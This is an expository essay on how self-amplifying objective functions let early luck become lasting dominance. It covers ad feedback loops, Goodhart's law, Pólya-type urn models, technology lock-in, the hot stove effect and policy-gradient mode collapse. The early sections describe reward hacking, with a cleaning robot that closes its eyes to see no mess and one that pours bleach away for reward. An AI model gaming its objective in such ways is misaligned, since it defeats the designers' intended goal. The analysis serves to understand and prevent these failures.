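# How self-amplifying objective functions turn early luck into lasting success

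## What a self-amplifying objective is

An objective function is the quantity that people build or train a system to increase, such as clicks for an advertising system, points for a game-playing program, or reward for a robot. It is self-amplifying when success on it makes further success easier, regardless of the merit of the option that succeeds. For example, a song near the top of a chart gets extra plays because of its position, and those plays help keep it there. This loop does little harm if the song rose because listeners liked it, but it can also keep a song near the top that got there by luck.

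The number is rarely what the designer cares about. Clicks, for example, stand in for the intended goal, which is the usefulness of an ad. Reward hacking means scoring high on the objective function in a way that defeats the intended goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and therefore closes its eyes. Goodhart's law is older and broader. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about British monetary policy, and its usual modern form is that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure. For example, the amount of bleach the robot uses may be a fair guide to how much it cleans, until it is rewarded for using bleach and pours it down the drain.

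Amodei and colleagues list feedback loops as one of six sources of reward hacking. Sometimes, they write, an objective function has "a component that can reinforce itself", and the component grows until it drowns out or badly distorts what the designer meant the function to represent. Their example is an ad system that displays popular ads in larger type. Larger type draws more clicks, which count as more popularity, so an ad that gets a brief burst of clicks becomes permanently dominant. They class this as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the link between measure and goal breaks because the objective has a self-amplifying part.

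The example makes two claims. The first, that large type attracts clicks, is easy to believe. The second, that a brief burst of popularity turns into permanent dominance, is much stronger, and whether it holds depends on numbers that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) does not give. The paper does not treat the simple cases as very dangerous, because testing can catch an ad system with an obviously broken loop at the cost of some lost revenue. It expresses more concern about complicated reward functions, systems that act over long periods, and loops that go unnoticed inside a larger system.

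### Where the larger type comes from

Amodei and colleagues credit the example to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a paper on causal inference that tests its methods on the ad system of the search engine Bing. The paper describes the same loop, with an ad's position as the amplifier instead of its type size. An ad can appear in the main column of the results page or in the sidebar, and users notice the main column more. A statistical model estimates how likely each ad is to draw a click, the system combines that estimate with the advertiser's bid to decide where each ad goes, and the resulting clicks become training data for later models.

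The type size in the example may owe more to *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014), a Google workshop paper on the maintenance costs of learning systems. This is an inference. The 2016 paper cites it next to Bottou for feedback loops in ad placement, though not at the example, and the 2014 paper's abstract lists "hidden feedback loops" and "undeclared consumers" among the risks. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the argument, describes an undeclared consumer as a program that silently takes a model's output as its own input. A module that sets type size from click rates, unknown to the team that measures those rates, would fit this description well. But the 2015 paper uses other examples of hidden loops. In one, a program picks products for a web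 page while another picks the reviews, and in the other, two investment firms' trading models react to each other.

A team that runs the whole ad system knows that placement affects clicks and can correct for that effect, but when the loop arises through an undeclared consumer, nobody sees the whole loop, so nobody thinks to correct for it.

### Two ads

Suppose ad A has a true click rate of 2% and ad B of 3%, both in ordinary type, and the system begins by showing each of them 200 times. On average, A gets 4 clicks and B gets 6. With so few clicks, the worse ad can lead by chance. If each view is an independent draw, A finishes ahead in 21% of such starts, the two tie in 11%, and B finishes ahead in 68%. In the starts where A leads, it averages 6 clicks and B fewer than 4. Their measured rates are then 3.0% and 1.9%, so A appears to have roughly B's true rate and B roughly A's.

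So far this is ordinary sampling error, not a loop, and it shrinks with more views. After 2,000 views of each ad, A would lead only about one time in fifty.

Now suppose the system sets the leading ad in larger type, which doubles the clicks on any ad. A, which leads by luck, gets clicks on 4% of its views, while B, in ordinary type, gets them on 3%. The system therefore keeps A in large type, and further data only confirms A's lead. If B had led after the first 200 views, it would have measured 6% against A's 2%, and its lead would have lasted too. The same two ads therefore have two stable outcomes, and early luck strongly affects which one occurs.

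To get the general condition, call the boost $k$, the factor by which the leader's favoured treatment multiplies its clicks, and let the true rates be $p_A$ and $p_B$, with B the better ad. While A leads, its measured rate tends towards $k\,p_A$ and B's towards $p_B$. The lead lasts if

$$k\,p_A > p_B, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad k > \frac{p_B}{p_A}.$$

For the early error to last, the boost must exceed the ratio of the true rates, here 3/2 = 1.5. A boost of 2 is large enough. With a boost of 1.3, A's measured rate in large type is only 2.6% in the long run, while B's is at least 3% in either size, so B eventually overtakes A. B then gets the large type and its measured rate rises to 3.9%, while A's falls back to 2%, so the loop still exaggerates the difference between the ads but no longer preserves the error.

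Lock-in, the state in which further experience no longer undoes an early lead, requires a little more than the inequality. At first the margin of 4% to 3% is narrow and B can still win back the lead by luck, so 21% is the chance that A gets the large type first, not exactly the chance that A keeps it. The argument also assumes that the system ranks ads on their whole record. If it used only the latest 200 views of each ad, B would come out ahead in about one in four new rankings, and A would keep losing its dominance. Permanent dominance requires either a long record or batches of data so large that luck stops mattering.

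The condition also limits the damage, since A can keep its lead only if B is less than $k$ times as good. With a doubling, the system may get a click rate of 4% when showing B in large type would have given it 6%, but an ad with a tenth of its rival's appeal cannot keep its lead. Lock-in is easiest between nearly equal options, where it does the least harm. For true rates of 2.9% and 3.0%, a boost of 1.04 is enough. The phrase about drowning out the intended goal fits best where the boost is large compared with the differences in merit. That may well happen when, as Amodei and colleagues describe it, a popular ad appears more and more prominently, so that the boost itself grows. Even then, an ad cannot keep its lead if its rival is better by a factor greater than the largest boost the system ever grants.

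### Taking the boost out again

If the designer knows the boost, they can divide it out. A's 4% in large type, divided by 2, is 2%, which is less than B's 3%, so B takes the lead. The correction need not be exact. With a true boost of 2, dividing by any number between about 1.33 and 3 gives a stable and correct order. Below 1.33, enough of the boost remains to keep A ahead. Above 3, the correction is too large, and whichever ad is in large type falls behind the other.

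Search advertising offers a version of this. Bottou and colleagues describe a system that estimates a separate click probability for every combination of ad and position, and in one simplified form they write it as

$$q_{i,p}(x) = \gamma_p\,\beta_i(x),$$

where $x$ is the context (the user's query, the time of day and so on), $\gamma_p$ depends only on the position $p$, and $\beta_i(x)$ only on the ad $i$ and the context. The position factor plays the part of the boost. An estimate of $\beta_i$ that is free of $\gamma_p$ gives an ad no credit for having had a good place on the page. The runaway ad of the 2016 example is thus what one should expect from a system that leaves this factor out or gets it badly wrong, and not from every system that treats popular ads better.

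Estimating the boost is harder than dividing by it. Suppose an engineer tries to estimate it from the system's logs by comparing A's click rate before and after its promotion. A was promoted because its first 200 views went well, so the same luck that put it ahead also inflates the "before" figure, which averages about 3.0% instead of 2%. The "after" figure is 4%, so the apparent boost is about 1.33, and dividing by 1.33 leaves A and B almost exactly level.

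Bottou and colleagues illustrate this problem with a comparison of treatments for kidney stones. A less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%. Yet open surgery did better on both small and large stones, because doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, who tend to recover anyway. The ad system is similarly selective in giving ads large type, and the standard solution, as in medicine, is to randomise. If the system picks the type size at random for a small share of views, those views show how large type affects clicks. Alternatively, it can rank ads using only their randomly chosen views in ordinary type, without estimating how much large type increases clicks.

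As another defence, Amodei and colleagues suggest training the reward function in advance and then keeping it fixed, so that the system's later behaviour cannot influence it. For the two ads, this would mean measuring both in ordinary type and never updating the result. That breaks the loop, but it also makes any measurement error permanent, and measurements based on 200 views of each ad put the two in the wrong order one time in five.

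### Measurement loops and sampling loops

Setting the leading ad in large type raises its measured click rate, so past success distorts the score itself. This is a measurement loop. Many systems instead favour their leaders by showing them more often. If the type never changes but the leading ad gets nine views out of ten, past success affects only how much data each ad yields. This is a sampling loop. A's measured rate settles at 2% and B's at 3%, though B's takes longer because it gets fewer views, and the system eventually ranks B above A.

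By the law of large numbers, the average over many views settles at the expected value of a single view in both cases. That value is the ad's true click rate in the sampling loop, but in the measurement loop it is the true rate times the boost, or 4% for A. More data reduces noise but doesn't remove the boost, so a million more views of each ad would only make the estimate of the wrong rate more precise.

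A sampling loop can still do lasting harm if it stops collecting data on one option. For example, a system might show only the current leader. In about one start in ten, A leads after 200 views each and B has 3 clicks or fewer, a recorded rate of at most 1.5%. A's recorded rate then settles at 2%, and unless A has a bad run early on, B is never shown again and its unlucky record never changes. If B had started with 5 clicks, a recorded rate of 2.5%, A's average would have fallen below B's and the system would have shown B again. The error lasts because the system gets no new data on B, and showing B occasionally, for as long as the system runs, would be enough to correct it.

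A sampling loop is close to what Sculley and colleagues call a direct feedback loop, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data. They write that the right tool, in principle, is a bandit algorithm, which mostly uses the option that looks best but deliberately keeps trying options whose value is uncertain. They add that such algorithms do not always scale to the number of options in real systems, and that some randomisation, or shielding part of the data from the model's influence, can reduce the loop's effects.

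Remedies of this kind may not fix a measurement loop. If a system shows A and B equally often but only A appears in large type, it will still record 4% against 3%. Inverse probability weighting divides each observed success by the probability that the system showed the option. This corrects for unequal exposure, but not for the doubling of clicks caused by large type, unless the weights also cover the choice of type. In practice, the loops occur together. The search ads that Bottou and colleagues describe get more clicks in a good position, and the same placement decisions change what data the system collects for later training.

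### Which kind of Goodhart failure it is

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link to a goal. Calling the ad example a special case of Goodhart's law doesn't specify which of the four applies.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If the measure equals the goal plus a random error, choosing the options that measure highest also favours large errors. Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Wind speed, for instance, may follow one rule near the ground and another above the atmosphere's boundary layer. Causal failure happens when the optimiser's own intervention changes the relationship, as when somebody uses a wind model to site windmills and then builds so many that they alter the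 wind. Adversarial failure involves other agents with goals of their own, such as the people in colonial India who are said to have bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The ad's large type fits best under metric manipulation, Manheim and Garrabrant's term for a subtype of causal failure in which the optimiser changes the measure without affecting the goal. Their example is a teacher who alters test scores, which doesn't improve anyone's learning. Large type similarly adds clicks without making the ad more useful.

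The match is inexact in a couple of places. In their simple model of metric manipulation, the optimiser sets the measure to a chosen value, so the measure carries no information about the goal. The boost only multiplies the true value, so A's 4% still depends on its true 2%. This is why the better ad wins with a boost of 1.3, and why dividing by the boost can recover the right order when the boost is 2. Division can't correct the teacher's altered scores.

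Also, no single kind of failure explains the whole case. Luck in the first 200 views puts A ahead, which is regressional failure, because the system picked the highest measured rate and that rate included a large error. The large type then keeps A ahead, which is causal failure. More data would correct the error if A got no boost, and without the early luck the boost would merely exaggerate a correct ranking. Extremal failure plays little part, since a click rate of 4% need not be unusual. Adversarial failure is possible but not necessary. Bottou and colleagues mention that advertisers can lift irrelevant ads in the ranking by temporarily raising their bids. If the boost is large enough to lock in a lead, doing so could secure a permanent position.

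The four types also largely leave out time. Manheim and Garrabrant mostly analyse a single act of selection or intervention. Only a footnote mentions evolution, where the survivors of one round determine the options in the next. A self-amplifying objective, however, always works in rounds. Whether A's lead survives depends on the size of the boost, how the record accumulates and the order in which the clicks happened to arrive. Analysing this requires a model that includes history, such as the urn models of probability theory, in which every draw changes the odds of the next.

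## Mathematical models of when early luck lasts

An urn model uses coloured balls to represent a self-amplifying competition. Each colour stands for an option, such as an ad, and each ball for one of that option's past successes. The number of balls of each colour determines the odds that its option will have the next success, and each success adds another ball of the same colour. The models contain little besides this feedback loop, so mathematicians can work out exactly how strong it must be for early luck to last.

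### Pólya's urn

The simplest version is an urn model that goes back to the mathematician George Pólya. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), he used it to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things. The urn begins with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After another red, it rises to 3/4. Neither colour is better than the other, so any advantage one gains comes from luck.

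Two reds in a row have a chance of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and so do two blacks. Red then black has a chance of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does black then red. After two draws, therefore, the number of reds is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The pattern continues. Any particular sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds has the probability

$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!},$$

whatever the order in which the reds came. There are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such orders, and multiplying the two gives $1/(n+1)$ for every $k$ from 0 to $n$.

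In the long run, the share of red also approaches a fixed value, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If red has 60% of the balls, the next ball has a 60% chance of being red, so on average the share stays the same, and new balls change it less and less. Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation before they accept this. They expect the law of large numbers to bring the share back to one half, but the urn has no such tendency.

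Early draws affect the final shares most. If red has 6 of the first 10 balls, black still ends up with the larger share in 25% of the possible continuations, compared with only 2% if red has 60 of the first 100. Red's share is 60% in both cases, but each new ball changes the shares much less when there are already 100.

### Weaker and stronger reinforcement

In Pólya's urn, the chance of drawing an option is proportional to the number of balls it has. A more general model makes this chance proportional to $n^p$, where $n$ is the option's number of balls and $p$ is a fixed exponent that sets the strength of the loop. The exponent is above 1 if a system shows the leading ad out of proportion to its success, and below 1 if it spreads views more evenly than past success would suggest.

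| Exponent $p$ | Chance that an option with 60% of the balls gets the next one | Shares in the long run | Lead in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | even | keeps changing hands |
| 0.75 | 58% | even | one option keeps it |
| 1 | 60% | random, anywhere from 0 to 1 | one option keeps it |
| 2 | 69% | one option takes everything | one option keeps it |

*Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* reports that Khanin and Khanin found the two thresholds, at 1/2 and 1, in a model of how neurons grow. Above 1, one option gets every ball from some point on, which this literature calls monopoly. Between 1/2 and 1 there is no monopoly, but one option eventually takes the lead for good. Its lead in number of balls keeps growing, but more slowly than the total, so the shares still approach 50%.

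A construction by the statistician Herman Rubin explains why the threshold for monopoly lies at 1. Give each option its own clock. An option with $n$ balls waits a random time for its next one, on average $1/n^p$, and the waits follow the exponential distribution, so that having waited already makes no difference to the time still to come. The chance that a given option's clock rings next is then proportional to $n^p$, exactly as in the urn, but the two clocks run independently of each other. With $p = 2$, an option that starts with one ball needs on average

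$$1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots \approx 1.64$$

units of time to collect infinitely many balls. One of the two options gets there first. At that moment its rival has only a finite number, and since the urn has by then used up all its draws, the rival never gets another. With $p = 1$ the sum is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$, which grows without limit, so neither option ever finishes and both keep receiving balls.

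The same clocks explain the threshold at 1/2. The gap between the times at which the two options reach $n$ balls is a sum of random differences, and its variance is proportional to the sum of $1/n^{2p}$. If that sum is finite, which happens when $p > 1/2$, the gap settles and one option stays ahead. If it is infinite, the gap keeps changing sign. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) covers general rules, including partly random ones, in which a function $f(n)$ replaces $n^p$. It proves that monopoly requires the sum of $1/f(n)$ to be finite, and that a lasting lead requires the sum of $1/f(n)^2$ to be finite.

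With an exponent of 2, monopoly can come very fast. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, there is a 54% chance that every later draw matches the first. In Pólya's urn that chance is zero. Monopoly can also take a long time. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) shows that the losing colour's number of balls has a power-law tail, so the loser occasionally collects a great many balls before it stops gaining. The paper also shows that a colour with more than half of the balls when the urn is already large will very probably keep its lead.

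### The general theorem

Powers are one family of rules, but more generally, let the chance that the next ball is red be some function $f(x)$ of red's present share $x$. On average, each draw changes that share by an amount roughly proportional to $f(x) - x$ divided by the number of balls. The share tends to rise where $f(x)$ is above $x$ and to fall where it is below.

If $f$ is continuous, the share must settle at a fixed point, a value at which $f(x) = x$. A fixed point is stable if the share tends to rise just below it and fall just above it. The share has a positive chance of ending at any stable fixed point it can reach from its start. It has no chance of ending at an unstable one strictly between 0 and 1, because random fluctuations push it off the point and the average drift then carries it further away. Pemantle credits the two-colour result on stable points to work from 1980. In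 *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987) analysed a wide class of such systems, which they called non-linear Pólya systems. Their point for economics was that a self-reinforcing system often has several possible end states, and early fluctuations select one.

Pemantle gives an example that could describe buyers who follow a crowd. Each newcomer asks three randomly chosen predecessors (possibly the same one twice) and copies the majority, so that

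$$f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3.$$

When an option has a 60% share, the next choice has a 64.8% chance of going to it. The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1, and 1/2 is unstable, so the share approaches 0 or 1. In Pólya's urn, $f(x) = x$ everywhere, so every share is a fixed point. The share can settle anywhere because none of these points attracts it.

Exactly proportional reinforcement is therefore a special case, because even a slight bend in the curve replaces its continuum of possible outcomes with an even split or a monopoly. To predict whether early luck will last, a designer needs to know the curve's shape, especially where it crosses the diagonal and how steeply.

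### Arthur's competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how such a curve can arise from sensible choices. His model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) has two technologies, A and B, that improve as more people adopt them. Buyers arrive one at a time, choose whichever technology is then worth more to them, and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and the model's only source of luck is the random order in which they arrive.

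Suppose that each adoption of a technology adds one unit to its value for later buyers. With no adopters, one type of buyer would value A 9.5 units more than B, and the other type would value B 4.5 units more than A. At first, all buyers follow their natural preference, so each arrival raises or lowers A's lead by one, as if by the toss of a coin. Once A is ahead by 5, even buyers who naturally prefer B get more value from A, so every later buyer chooses A. Once B is ahead by 10, every later buyer chooses B. Arthur calls these points absorbing barriers.

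The standard formula for such a gamble gives A a 10/15, or two-thirds, chance of winning, and the contest lasts 50 buyers on average. The average buyer is 2.5 units better off if everybody uses A than if everybody uses B, so in a third of all histories the order of the first few dozen arrivals commits the market to the worse technology. Each buyer correctly picks the better option available at the time, but doesn't count the effect of that choice on later buyers.

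A small subsidy can shift the barriers before one technology has won, but it can do little afterwards, because each new adoption widens the gap the subsidy would have to close. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that expectations can strengthen the tendency toward lock-in, because buyers have another reason to choose a technology early if they foresee that it will win.

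Increasing returns do not always lead to lock-in. Arthur notes that if improvements run out and both technologies reach a ceiling, buyers may return to their natural preferences and the two can share the market. When returns fall with adoption, as with hydroelectric power once the good dam sites are gone, the barriers are reflecting rather than absorbing, and the shares even out.

Arthur's lock-in differs from the lock-in of the ad in larger type because in his model adoption improves a technology. By the time A has won, it is better than B currently is. The loss is what B could have become, which is hard to demonstrate. Arthur's historical examples include the QWERTY keyboard and petrol cars' victory over steam cars. For the cars, he cites a 1970 study at NASA, the American space agency, which concluded that a steam engine could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more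 to fuel. But the study compares a mature technology with a design for one that hardly anyone had developed for decades. The theorem proves that early luck can lock in the technology with less potential, and the examples make it plausible that this sometimes happened.

### Options that differ in merit

In Pólya's urn, neither colour is better than the other. We can add a difference in quality by replacing the colours with the two ads from the earlier calculation, whose true click rates are 2% for A and 3% for B. The system shows each ad with a probability proportional to its number of balls, and each click on an ad adds one ball for it. The type size stays the same throughout.

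The ad system has a measurement loop because it ranks ads by total clicks instead of clicks per view. Past success changes only how often each ad appears, as in a sampling loop, but ads that appear more often get more clicks and therefore higher scores.

Even so, the better ad eventually wins, and early luck can only delay this. Mathematicians call this model a randomly reinforced urn. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives the theorem that the share of the colour with the higher average reinforcement tends to 1 with probability one.

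The delay can be very long. In the version with clocks, the two ads grow like bank accounts with different interest rates. A's weight, meaning its number of balls, grows on average as $e^{0.02t}$ and B's as $e^{0.03t}$, each multiplied by a random factor that depends mostly on the first few clicks. Eliminating the time $t$ gives

$$W_A \approx C\,W_B^{2/3}.$$

With these click rates, the weaker option's weight grows as the two-thirds power of the stronger option's, so the weaker option's share falls as one over the cube root of the number of draws. The effect of early luck persists in the random constant $C$. *Infinite-color randomly reinforced urns with dominant colors* (2021) proves a corresponding rate for urns with any number of colours.

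If $C$ is 1, A has 100 clicks when B has 1,000, and A still gets 9% of the views. A's share falls to 1% only when B has a million clicks, which takes more than 33 million views. A, the worse ad, can also stay ahead for some time. If both ads start with one ball, A leads in about 9% of runs when B averages 1,000 clicks, and in about 1% when B averages a million.

The process almost stops when the options are nearly equal. For click rates of 2.9% and 3.0%, the exponent is 29/30, so the number of clicks must grow about a billionfold to halve the ratio of A's weight to B's. The better ad would eventually win, but no real advertising campaign would last long enough, so in practice the first few clicks decide the outcome.

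With stronger reinforcement, the worse option can win outright. If the system shows the ads in proportion to the square of their click counts, one of them eventually takes every further click. When both start with one ball, Rubin's clocks give a 31% chance that this ad is A. The rule effectively gives the leader a boost equal to the ratio of the two counts, so A's share of clicks tends to grow once A has more than 1.5 times as many clicks as B. This is the same condition as for the ad in larger type, but here the boost has no ceiling, so even an ad with a tenth of its rival's appeal wins permanently in about one run in 500.

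### The hot stove effect

Luck can also last because a system stops collecting evidence. Suppose a learner compares a new option with a familiar one that it knows is worth 0. Each trial of the new option is worth +1 or −1. The learner keeps trying the new option until the total from those trials falls below 0, then returns to the familiar option for good.

A new option that succeeds 60% of the time is worth +0.2 per trial, so it is the better choice. Yet the learner abandons it if its total ever drops below zero, which happens with probability 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. Otherwise, the learner keeps trying it, and the measured average settles at the true value of +0.2. An option that succeeds only 40% of the time may begin with a lucky streak, but the streak leads to more trials, which eventually bring its total below zero, and the learner abandons it.

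The errors that last are therefore underestimates, because learners keep trying a lucky option, and further results correct its record, but they stop trying an unlucky one. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. They argued that it biases learners against new and risky options, since an option with widely varying results is more likely to do badly at first.

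In a pure sampling loop of this kind, an inferior option can hold first place only if a better option had bad luck early on. New trials should therefore go to the options the system has dropped rather than to the leader, which already has the most data.

### Success as evidence of merit

Reinforcement can carry a weak option to the top, which weakens the link between success and quality. Denrell and Liu (2021), in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, show that it can also reverse this link over part of the range of outcomes, so that more successful options are worse on average.

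In their model, consumers arrive one by one and choose between two products at the same price. Product 1 has a quality $q_1$ drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its rival has a quality of 0.5. With $m$ for product 1's current market share, the next consumer chooses it with the probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(q_1 - 0.5) - 2b(m - 0.5)}},$$

where $a$ is the weight of quality and $b$ the weight of popularity. This is another urn function, so the theorem on fixed points applies. For two products of equal quality, the slope of the curve at an even split is $b/2$. Below $b = 2$ the curve is flatter than the diagonal there, and the even split is stable. Above 2 it is steeper, the even split becomes unstable, and a lucky start leads to a high share and an unlucky start to a low one.

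Quality still affects how high or low a product's market share ends up. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2.5$, an excellent product ($q_1 = 0.9$) that starts well nearly always has more than 90% of the market after 100 consumers, while a poor one ($q_1 = 0.1$) has about 80%. After a bad start, the excellent product ends near 15% and the poor one below 10%. A share of 80% is therefore a sign of a poor product that started well, and a share of 15% is a sign of a good product that started badly. As market share increases, average quality rises, falls in the middle range and then rises again towards the top. Denrell and Liu call this the outcome-quality dip, and they prove that in the long run it occurs whenever $b$ exceeds 2, for any continuous distribution of quality.

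Popularity has a limited influence in this model because a market share cannot exceed 1, and this also limits lock-in. With the same weights, only products with a quality between about 0.35 and 0.65 can end up either ahead of or behind the rival in the long run. If consumers respond to the number of earlier buyers instead of the share, the limit disappears. The winner then takes the whole market whatever its quality, and there is no dip, because all winners have the same share and are on average better than the losers.

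A dip can occur without a reinforcing loop. Suppose an outcome is the sum of quality, which runs from 1 to 4, and a grant of resources that only some candidates receive. If the grant is worth more than 1, a candidate of quality 2 who gets it does better than a candidate of quality 3 who doesn't. A dip requires two clearly different levels of support, some errors in allocating it, and a support level large enough to outweigh a difference in quality. A reinforcing process is one common way to produce these conditions.

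An earlier model by the same two researchers, published in 2012, concerns the most extreme successes. In this model, the strength of reinforcement differs between settings, and the observer doesn't know how strong it is. An extreme success then suggests a setting with strong reinforcement, where success is weak evidence of quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all songs are good. In most markets, 80% of the good songs and 20% of the mediocre ones become hits, and no song does better than that. In a few markets with a strong loop, 30% of the good songs and 20% of the mediocre ones become enormous hits, and the rest fail. An ordinary hit then has an 80% chance of being good, while an enormous hit has only a 60% chance. Denrell and Liu point out in the later paper that this argument fails if everybody already knows that the loop in a given market is strong.

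The path to success may be more informative than the level of success. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) finds that success after an early failure is especially impressive when failure hurts the prospects of weak candidates more than those of strong ones. Similarly, in Denrell and Liu's market model, the dip disappears in some cases if the observer separates the products that the first consumer chose from those they rejected.

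#### The dip in film sales

Denrell and Liu looked for the dip in the film industry, where studios back a few likely successes heavily and cinemas drop films that open badly. They compared North American box-office sales, adjusted for ticket prices, with average user ratings on the Internet Movie Database. For 972 action and adventure films, the average rating rises with sales up to about $100,000, mostly falls until about $10 million, and rises again above $25 million. For 2,448 dramas, the average rating rises with sales across almost the whole range. This difference fits the theory, because action films tend to open either in a great many cinemas or in far fewer, while most dramas open in few.

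Two films illustrate the extremes. *Speed 2* opened in 2,615 cinemas because its predecessor had been a success, and it earned $48 million despite a rating of 3.7 out of 10. Distributors avoided *The Boondock Saints* after the Columbine school massacre, so it ran in only five cinemas for one week and earned $30,471, despite a rating of 7.8.

The statistical support for the dip is moderate. Denrell and Liu tested the decline with two cuts of the data. One gave a clearly negative slope (p = 0.013), but the other gave a much flatter one (p = 0.07). Ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality, particularly for a film that few people saw, since those few may have been the people most likely to enjoy it. The data show that large support can make sales diverge from ratings, but they are weaker evidence about early luck, because a studio decides to open a film in 3,000 cinemas before any tickets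 are sold, based on its own forecast, however poor.

### What the models take for granted

Most of the theorems describe what happens after infinitely many draws, which can be a poor guide to any real period. Pemantle discusses a variant by Bernard Friedman in which each draw also adds balls of the opposite colour. Even if a draw adds 1,000 balls of its own colour and only one of the other, the shares eventually become equal, which ends any lock-in. But the rate Pemantle quotes implies that halving an imbalance requires the total number of draws to grow by a factor of about $10^{150}$. Denrell and Liu find something similar in a version of their market where the choice probability is a simple weighted average of quality and market share. The dip vanishes in the long run, but with a weight of 0.1 on quality it remains after 20,000 consumers.

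In the urn models, every past draw also continues to affect the odds, which makes a lead durable under proportional reinforcement. In a system that discards old data, like the one that ranked ads on their latest 200 views, later luck can reverse an early lead, although under strong reinforcement this may still take a very long time.

The models also assume that no new options arrive and that merit never changes. Under the squared rule, a newcomer with one success has about one chance in a million of winning the next one against a leader with 1,000. Yet Denrell and Liu cite several studies of markets in which better products arrived late and overtook established ones. Reinforcement in those markets must have been weaker than the rule assumes, or had a ceiling, or the newcomers must have found a way around it, such as by attracting users whom the leader served badly.

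The greatest difficulty is that the strength of reinforcement is an input to the models, and it may be impossible to estimate from one history. Pólya's urn is an extreme case. The probability of a sequence of draws depends only on how many reds it contains, so a theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that the draws look exactly like tosses of a coin whose bias somebody picked at random beforehand and then kept fixed. Suppose red wins 80% of a long series. An observer with only that record cannot tell whether red was better from the start or had a lucky beginning in a contest between equals, and more data from the same urn will not help. The observer could distinguish the two explanations only by restarting the competition, where the coin would give 80% again but the urn could give any percentage, or by deliberately giving one side an early success and checking whether it leads to more.

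## Mathematical analysis of learning algorithms

The urn models leave the strength of reinforcement open, but a learning algorithm's update rule determines how much each success raises the chance of trying the same action again. For simple tasks, we can therefore calculate whether early luck will last. The usual test case is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a reward for it.

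### The softmax update

A policy is the rule by which a learner chooses, usually a set of probabilities. Many learners store a number $z_i$ for each option and convert these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

If outcome $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, the average reward is $\bar r = \sum_k p_k r_k$. Policy-gradient methods move every $z_i$ a small step in whichever direction raises this average. A slight increase in $z_i$ raises $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers each other probability $p_k$ at the rate $p_i p_k$. Hence

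$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i - \sum_{k\neq i} p_i p_k r_k = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

The difference $r_i - \bar r$ is the outcome's advantage, $a_i$. Each outcome's update is therefore its probability times its advantage. The probability appears because the learner credits an outcome only when it produces that outcome.

Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the first two outcomes each have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying each advantage by its probability gives updates of 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common outcome's lead grows even though both have the same reward. The urn model based on an ad's total clicks, rather than its clicks per view, favoured common options in the same way.

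### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this multiplier makes mode collapse inevitable. Mode collapse is the concentration of a system's outputs on one or a few options when others are as good. They start from the ratio of two probabilities, which changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

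The outcome that happens to have the largest product of probability and advantage gains probability relative to all the others. This increases its product, and the loop continues until that outcome has all the probability. Sinha and colleagues claim that the ratio of its probability to the others' grows exponentially, that the process is irreversible, and that it can happen even when rewards are equal.

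The formula is correct, but these claims do not follow from it. If all rewards are equal, each equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the multiplier has no effect. Under the exact dynamics, the policy then does not change, so one that starts at 90% and 10% stays there.

With two equally good outcomes and one worse, the loop does operate. Let the rewards be 1, 1 and 0, and let $q$ be the probability of the worse outcome. Both good outcomes have the advantage $q$, so

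$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = p_1 q, \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = p_2 q.$$

The leader gains faster, but only while the worse outcome still has some probability to lose. Dividing one equation by the other gives $dz_1/dz_2 = e^{z_1 - z_2}$, so $e^{-z_2} - e^{-z_1}$ is constant. If outcome 1 starts ahead, this constant is positive, so $z_2$ levels off as $z_1$ rises without limit. Over time, $q$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and the ratio $p_1/p_2$ grows as $\sqrt{t}$.

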